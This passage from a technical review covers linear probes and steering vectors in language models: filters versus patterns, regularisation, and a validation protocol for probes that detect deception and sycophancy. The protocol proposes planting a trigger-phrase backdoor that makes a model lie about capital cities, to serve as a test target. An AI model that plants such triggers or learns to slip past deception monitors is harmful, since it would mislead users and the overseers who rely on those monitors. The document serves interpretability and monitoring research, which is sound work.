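A generative language model has no reward head, but its last layer is also linear, and its weights are also in the model file. This layer, the unembedding, has one row $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The dot product $u_t \cdot h$ is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. When we compare two tokens, the rest of the softmax cancels:

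$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (u_a - u_b)\cdot h.$$

The difference between two rows is therefore a known readout, as exact as a reward direction. A single row is less informative, because adding the same vector to every row changes all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Direct logit attribution, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, projects each layer's output onto these rows, as component attribution projects it onto $w_r$. The final norm needs the same care as in a reward model. Gemma 2 also squashes its logits before the softmax, so for that model the equation holds only for the unsquashed logits.

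Researchers can thus test a probing pipeline on the chat model they want to study. They collect final states from prompts that end in a yes-or-no question and sample each label, "Yes" or "No", from the model's own probabilities for those two tokens. With enough data, logistic regression must then return $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$, as with Bradley–Terry labels on a reward model. Researchers still have to choose the tokens, since "Yes", "yes" and "YES" have separate rows. Reward models require no such choice, which Nadaf gives as one reason they are easier to interpret.

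### Concepts without a stored direction

The yes-minus-no direction determines which of the two words the model gives a higher probability. No row of the unembedding corresponds to deception, truth or intent, so there is no stored vector against which to check a probe for one of these.

The labels are also uncertain. A researcher can compute a reward exactly but has to decide what counts as deception, usually by instructing the model to lie or asking another model to judge the text. Even if the labels are good, the model may not use the information the probe reads. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a probe can score highly when the concept accounts for much of the variance in the model's states, but also when it accounts for only a small share and is still linearly readable because the state is high-dimensional.

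There may not be a single direction to find, either. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a direction for each question by averaging the states that gave the right answer in a direct-answer run, then subtracting half the average of the states that didn't. Rotating the last state of the direct-answer prompt towards this direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 46% to 85%. The model then wrote about 19 tokens per question instead of one, and worked through short intermediate steps when it had to compute the answer. Using the average direction across all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%. The researchers used the correct answers to select the states, so the gain may come from directions that simply carry the answers to their questions. But the failure of the average direction shows that a direction can work for individual inputs without representing anything general.

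### Filter or pattern

A reward head is a filter, the direction along which to read a quantity. For some uses of a probe, the pattern, which is the direction in which the states move as the quantity changes, is a better choice. For example, if a concept moves the states along $v$, a linear classifier with weights $w$ ignores the concept only when $w \cdot v = 0$, so its weights must be perpendicular to the pattern. In the two-coordinate example, the filter is $(0.1, 1)$ and the pattern is $(10, 1)$. A classifier with weights $(1, -0.1)$ is perpendicular to the filter but still responds strongly to the concept, because its dot product with the pattern is 9.9.

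Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested this on images of birds. In their training data, landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water, so a classifier could fit the labels using the background alone. The researchers estimated a background direction from separate images and penalised the classifier for relying on it. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With a frozen image encoder, accuracy was about 90% when they used the difference of means as the background direction, and about 80% when they used the weights of a logistic probe trained on the same images.

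They also tried directions in between and beyond. If $R^2(v)$ is how well a direction predicts the concept and $V(v)$ is the variance of the states along it, they chose the direction that maximises

$$R^2(v)\,V(v)^{\gamma}.$$

$\gamma = 0$ gives the least-squares filter, $\gamma = 1$ gives the difference of means, and large values approach the direction of greatest variance. Worst-group accuracy was 61% to 63% at $\gamma = 0$, rose quickly as $\gamma$ increased, and levelled off between $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$. The low accuracy at $\gamma = 0$ probably overstates the disadvantage of filters, because the directions were estimated from 512 images in 384 dimensions, which is barely enough data for a stable filter.

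The difference of means also has theoretical support. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proves that it is the safest direction to add to a state when the model's weights are unknown, since for any other direction some plausible readout would respond weakly or in the wrong way. When the readout is known, another direction can work better. In the two-coordinate example, a step of length 1 raises the reward by 0.20 along the difference of means and by 1.00 along $w$.

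#### Five probes and three behaviours

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared directions for detection and for steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using five probes. Four of them paired a fitting method, either difference of means or logistic regression, with a way of handling tokens, either using the last one or averaging over all of them. The fifth was a logistic probe that learned which tokens to weight.

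The probes were trained to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, and tested on unfamiliar data. The effect of steering was measured by asking the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour and recording how far steering moved its preference for "YES" over "NO". A value of 1 equals the natural gap between transcripts with and without the behaviour. The last-token probes were not used for steering. Unless otherwise stated, the table gives results for a dose of 2 (two class gaps).

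| Behaviour and test data | Best detector (AUROC) | Steering: difference of means | Learned weighting | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, answers identical | Difference of means, averaged (0.992) | 0.046 | about 0.01 | −0.087 |
| Deception, answers differ | Logistic, averaged (0.706) | 0.349 | 0.214 | – |
| High stakes, real conversations | Logistic, averaged (0.774) | 1.34 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
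| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Difference of means, last token (0.879) | −0.92 at a dose of 1 | 0.77 | near 0 |

Bajwa and Poesio conclude that for deception and high stakes, logistic probes detect better and differences of means steer better, and that the pattern reverses for sycophancy. The evidence is stronger for steering than for detection, where the logistic probe led by only 0.722 to 0.696 on the two deception sets combined and a difference of means did better on one of them. As they suggest, the reversal may come from the data. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in the final answer, so averaging over tokens diluted the signal in the difference of means they used for steering.

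A known readout helps to interpret the steering results. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that a dose of 1 closes the gap between the two classes, which for a logistic direction presumably means the gap in the probe's own score. If the model's output depended on the state only through that score, adding the difference between the classes would have the same effect as the step along the probe's weights. In the two-coordinate example, the classes differ by $(11.3, 1.13)$, and adding this difference raises the reward by 2.26. Adding $(0.22, 2.24)$, a step along $w$ only a fifth as long, raises it by the same amount. On the high-stakes data the two effects were 1.34 and 0.32, which suggests that the readout in the model's later layers did not lie along the logistic probe's weights, even though those weights detected high-stakes conversations best.

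A researcher who wants a monitor can therefore use a filter without claiming that the model uses it. The pattern is the better default for steering, or for training a model to ignore a concept. Fel and colleagues draw the same distinction for SAEs. An SAE's encoder acts as a filter because it detects a latent, and its decoder acts as a pattern because it writes the latent back into the state.

### How much to regularise

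Tests on a reward head favour weak regularisation, because least squares recovers $w_r$ exactly from enough scores, while ridge regression pulls the estimate towards the pattern. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (*Pretty Linear Liars*, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion for two generative models in which they knew what an intervention should do.

The first model was a small transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor must track the probability of each hidden state, and any set of these probabilities determines an exact prediction for the next symbol. The second was Llama-2-7B completing "was born in 19" for 8,000 named people. Emneby and colleagues swapped the component along a probe's direction between two people and checked whether the decade predicted for the first person changed to the second person's. As a reference, they used distributed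 alignment search, trained on the same kind of swap.

| Model and direction | Error in reading the target | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Small transformer, alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 |

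Least squares read the target best in both models, but intervening along its direction had almost no effect on their outputs. On Llama, its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A true filter would have passed this test, because swapping the component along $w_r$ between two final states swaps their scores exactly. The comparison somewhat favors ridge, because the researchers chose the penalty that gave the lowest intervention error.

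Their explanation starts from the weight that a probe gives to a principal axis of the states. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the axis and $c$ is its covariance with the target, the weight is

$$\frac{c}{\sigma^2 + k},$$

where $k$ is the ridge penalty on the average error, or zero for least squares. An axis unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance. Take 8,000 examples, a target with a standard deviation of 1, and two axes. One has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target, so least squares gives it a weight of 0.5. The other is unrelated and has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its typical weight is 1.1. With $k = 1.25$, the value that worked best on Llama, the weights become 0.22 and 0.0001.

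Testing the probe on new names would have exposed part of the problem. With 4,096 weights and 8,000 examples, the usual least-squares formula predicts an error of about 0.28 on new data, which is four times the error in the table and no better than ridge. The small transformer is stronger evidence because its dataset contained every possible sequence up to length eight, so there was no sampling error and no new data to test on. The transformer's low-variance directions did carry information about the target, but the network didn't use it.

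The advice to regularise weakly holds for reward heads because a reward is an exact linear function of the last layer's state. It doesn't transfer to probes for concepts in middle layers, where the target is only approximately a linear function of the state and a probe can use low-variance directions in many ways to reduce the remaining error. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect under intervention, which is possible whenever the researcher knows what the intervention should do.

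Training accuracy can't guide the choice. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that logistic regression without a penalty perfectly separated the training examples for all 148 concepts it tested, which is expected when there are far more dimensions than examples.

### Comparing two directions

Without a reference vector, researchers often compare probes with each other, and the result depends on the measure. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that such comparisons must specify which changes to a representation only change how it is described. Suppose we multiply every state in a layer by an invertible matrix $A$ and let the next layer undo it. The network computes the same outputs, but a pattern $v$ becomes $Av$ and a filter $w$ becomes $(A^{-1})^\top w$. The ordinary cosine between two filters can change, even though each filter gives the same scores as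 before. Their Mahalanobis cosine, which is the correlation between those scores, stays the same, as does the dot product of a filter and a pattern.

The ordinary cosine can also be a poor guide to what steering vectors do. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or examples. Cosines between vectors from different kinds of prompt ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors had similar average effects, and between many of the kinds, the correlation in success across behaviours was above 0.8. Correlations across individual questions were much lower and sometimes negative, so the vectors weren't interchangeable. A comparison of steering vectors should include their effects on the same inputs.

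### Supervised probes or SAE latents

The tests with known features support using supervised probes when labels are available. Probes detected synthetic features better than the original SAE designs did, and SAE latents were no better than single coordinates at isolating variables in language models. SAEs are more useful when nobody has labelled the concept.

Fel and colleagues show that a chest X-ray classifier for collapsed lungs can learn to rely on the drain that doctors insert to treat them. When every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data had a drain and nobody else did, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33%. Training on balanced data raised it to 56%. They then trained an SAE and used a language model to identify which of 120 latents marked something other than the disease. They built an eight-dimensional space from those latents and penalised the classifier for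 relying on it. In several cases, this matched or exceeded the result from balanced data.

The space contained almost all of the direction that Fel and colleagues had computed from drain labels. That direction's projection onto the space had a length of 0.98, compared with about 0.10 for a random direction. This is a good test of a set of SAE directions, but it requires labels. The accuracy comparison is weaker because each of the four test groups had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

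### Attribution, intervention and individual inputs

Direct logit attribution is exact for the last layer's contribution to a chosen pair of tokens, but it misses effects that pass through later layers. Showing that a model uses a concept in layer 12 therefore requires an intervention.

The researcher must also measure something other than the probe's own score. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "linear": measuring a feature with a dot product, changing it by adding a vector, and separating examples with a boundary. If $v$ has length 1, adding $\alpha v$ to a state $h$ raises $v \cdot h$ by $\alpha$, so the probe's score rises after steering by definition.

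Different outcome measures can also disagree. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, steering often changed the model's answer about a transcript but hardly changed the text it wrote. But for sycophancy, steering with the difference of means at a dose of 1 raised a language model's rating of sycophancy in the replies from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, while making the steered model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic. Coherence fell to 4.2 out of 10, so part of the high rating may reflect damaged text.

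Steering can also fail on many individual inputs even when its average effect is positive. Braun steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as short-sightedness. For each behaviour, he averaged the differences between 250 pairs of states and added the result at layer 13. He then measured the change in a known readout, the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The average effect was positive for most behaviours, but about a third of individual answers moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. A random vector would move about half of the answers the wrong way on average, so steering was no more reliable than chance for the worst behaviours.

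Braun found that steering was less reliable when the individual differences in the training data pointed in different directions, and when the two classes overlapped along the difference of means. The average cosine between the differences and the steering vector measures how well the differences align. If the differences are all about equally long, this average is the steering vector's length divided by the length of a typical difference. His figures imply an average cosine of about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least.

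He also found that logistic regression separated the classes with little overlap, even for behaviours that steered badly. We can learn little from this separation, because he had only 1,000 training states in 4,096 dimensions. Overlap along the difference of means is more informative, since that direction isn't fitted to separate the training examples.

### Baselines

Steering with a vector should at least be compared with steering along a random direction of the same length. Fel and colleagues steered OLMo 3, an open language model, with a sycophancy vector and measured how often the model abandoned its answer when a user objected. The vector could move this rate anywhere from 0% to 90%, while a random direction could lower it only to 43%, so most of the reduction was specific to the vector.

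When Fel and colleagues used their sycophancy vectors to read text rather than to steer the model, however, the tokens that most activated the vectors resembled those that most activated a random vector. Automated descriptions of the sycophancy vectors were mostly about formatting and sentence boundaries. Removing the 30,000 preference pairs that most activated the best vector reduced sycophancy only slightly. A vector can therefore control a behaviour without being much use for finding it in text.

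For detection, shuffled labels measure how well a probe can score by chance. A probe on the words alone shows whether the vocabulary reveals the concept, and a probe on a randomly initialised or untuned model shows whether training created the information. Bajwa and Poesio note that their own study lacks a test of whether their probes can tell sycophantic agreement from honest agreement, which is needed because both repeat the user's claim.

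### Learned feedback patterns

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to connect reward models with generative ones. They trained small language models on a known reward and then probed the models for what they had learned. To calculate the reward, they added up published sentiment ratings for words, each from −4 to 4, divided the sum by 5 and limited the result to the range from −10 to 10. They knew the true value of every word exactly, but not whether or where the model stored it.

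The researchers chose the five MLP layers that training had changed most, trained SAEs on them, and fitted a linear regression to the SAEs' reconstructions. The regression's target was the distance between the activations for an emotional word and for a neutral one in the same sentence, made positive for positive words and negative for negative ones, rather than the sentiment ratings themselves. They then compared its predictions with the true ratings.

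| Model | Kendall correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 |
| Regression with random weights | −0.037 | 0.55 |

Marks and colleagues describe the correlation for Pythia-160m as high, but it is 0.093, which means that the probe ordered about 55% of word pairs correctly, where chance is 50%. They also found that the same probe predicted the right sign for 82% of positive words and 91% of negative ones. If both results came from the same words, the sign accuracy alone would imply a correlation of about 0.36, so the results are hard to reconcile unless they come from different sets of words.

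In a second experiment, they tuned models on preferences for helpful answers or for toxic ones, and trained logistic probes to tell positive examples from negative ones. Accuracy was at least 99.8% in all eight cases. Near-perfect accuracy on such a coarse task is weak evidence that the models learned the feedback, because the positive and negative texts were deliberate rewrites that differed in content. The random-weight baseline shows only that an untrained probe fails. Probing each model before tuning would show how much the feedback added. In a similar comparison by Huo and colleagues, a chat model came within five points of a reward model.

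Ablating the latents that GPT-4 had linked to sentiment gave mixed results. The average reward of generated text fell from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70m, but stayed at 1.43 for GPT-Neo-125m.

Later research on learned preferences has mostly moved to reward models, where the output is a single score and researchers can calculate each latent's contribution to it. Fel and colleagues returned to generative models and used a different scalar, the margin in direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the margin measures how much more the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than it did before training. When the researchers penalised the margin's dependence on a sycophancy direction, OLMo 3 7B gained nearly all of DPO's usual improvement on benchmarks, while its sycophancy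 stayed close to its level before DPO.

Training a probe to predict the margin, instead of using distances between activations as a substitute, could also improve on the original experiment. The labels would be exact because the margin can be calculated exactly from the model's token probabilities. However, the margin is not a linear function of any single state, so it would not provide an exact direction.

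### Which results transfer

The case for transfer is strongest between closely related models. Skywork built its 8B reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Bajwa and Poesio probed. Both have 32 layers and hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes showed that Llama 3.1 8B also has the uneven variances that make filters differ from patterns. Researchers can test how similar the two models are in this respect by measuring the covariance of the states in each.

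The argument against applying these results to probes of generative models is that a reward head is easier to study. It has one output, its direction applies only at the last layer, and training shaped the final state so that this direction would carry the score. Deception may involve several directions or a curve, may matter only in middle layers, and may account for very little of the variance, and no training objective required the model to make deception readable. A yes-minus-no direction has the same limitation as a reward head, because training also shaped the final state for the unembedding.

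The results that follow from the algebra apply to any model: a difference of means is a pattern, a strong ridge penalty moves a probe towards the pattern, and a probe fitted to fewer examples than dimensions can't determine the direction. The size of each effect depends on the covariance and the number of examples, so researchers need to recalculate it for the layer they probe and can't use the cosine of 0.4 with $w_r$ on Skywork to predict the result for a deception probe.

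Because this test is easy, failing it reveals more about a pipeline's other results than passing it does. If a pipeline should recover $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$ but doesn't, there is no reason to trust the direction it finds for deception. Even when it succeeds, we still know nothing about whether the model has a direction for deception or uses it.

### A validation protocol

A researcher with a probe meant to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can test it on three targets, each less well understood than the last, and fix the method before moving to the next.

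1. *A known readout.* Run the same code on final states labelled "Yes" or "No" from the model's own probabilities. Compare the probe with $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$, using the cosine that a sound method should reach with that penalty and sample size. Repeat the test on Skywork's reward direction. A shortfall at this stage points to the code, the final norm, the penalty or the amount of data.

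2. *A planted or behavioural target.* Fine-tune a copy of the model to give wrong answers about capital cities whenever a certain phrase appears, and confirm that it still answers correctly without the phrase. Train the probe on other kinds of lie and test it on these. The researcher then knows which answers are false and what triggers them, though not which direction the model uses. To choose the penalty and the layer, use a property with a checkable output, such as birth year, and keep the settings that work best under intervention.

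3. *The unknown target.* Test the probe on kinds of deception that differ from the training data in both wording and situation. In Bajwa and Poesio's study, three of the five deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on familiar data, but none exceeded 0.706 on role-played lies. Report detection and steering separately, along with the share of individual cases that move the wrong way and the results for random directions and shuffled labels.

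The researcher should repeat the third test after any further training of the model. In Fel and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, the AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931 during training, while a newly fitted linear probe remained perfect. If the old probe fails and a new linear one works, the concept has moved to another direction. In one of their image experiments, both kinds of linear probe performed close to chance after an erasure method was applied to a middle layer. A nonlinear probe on the same layer still had an AUROC above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. If a linear probe fails, the researcher should therefore try a nonlinear probe and other layers before concluding that the model has lost the concept.
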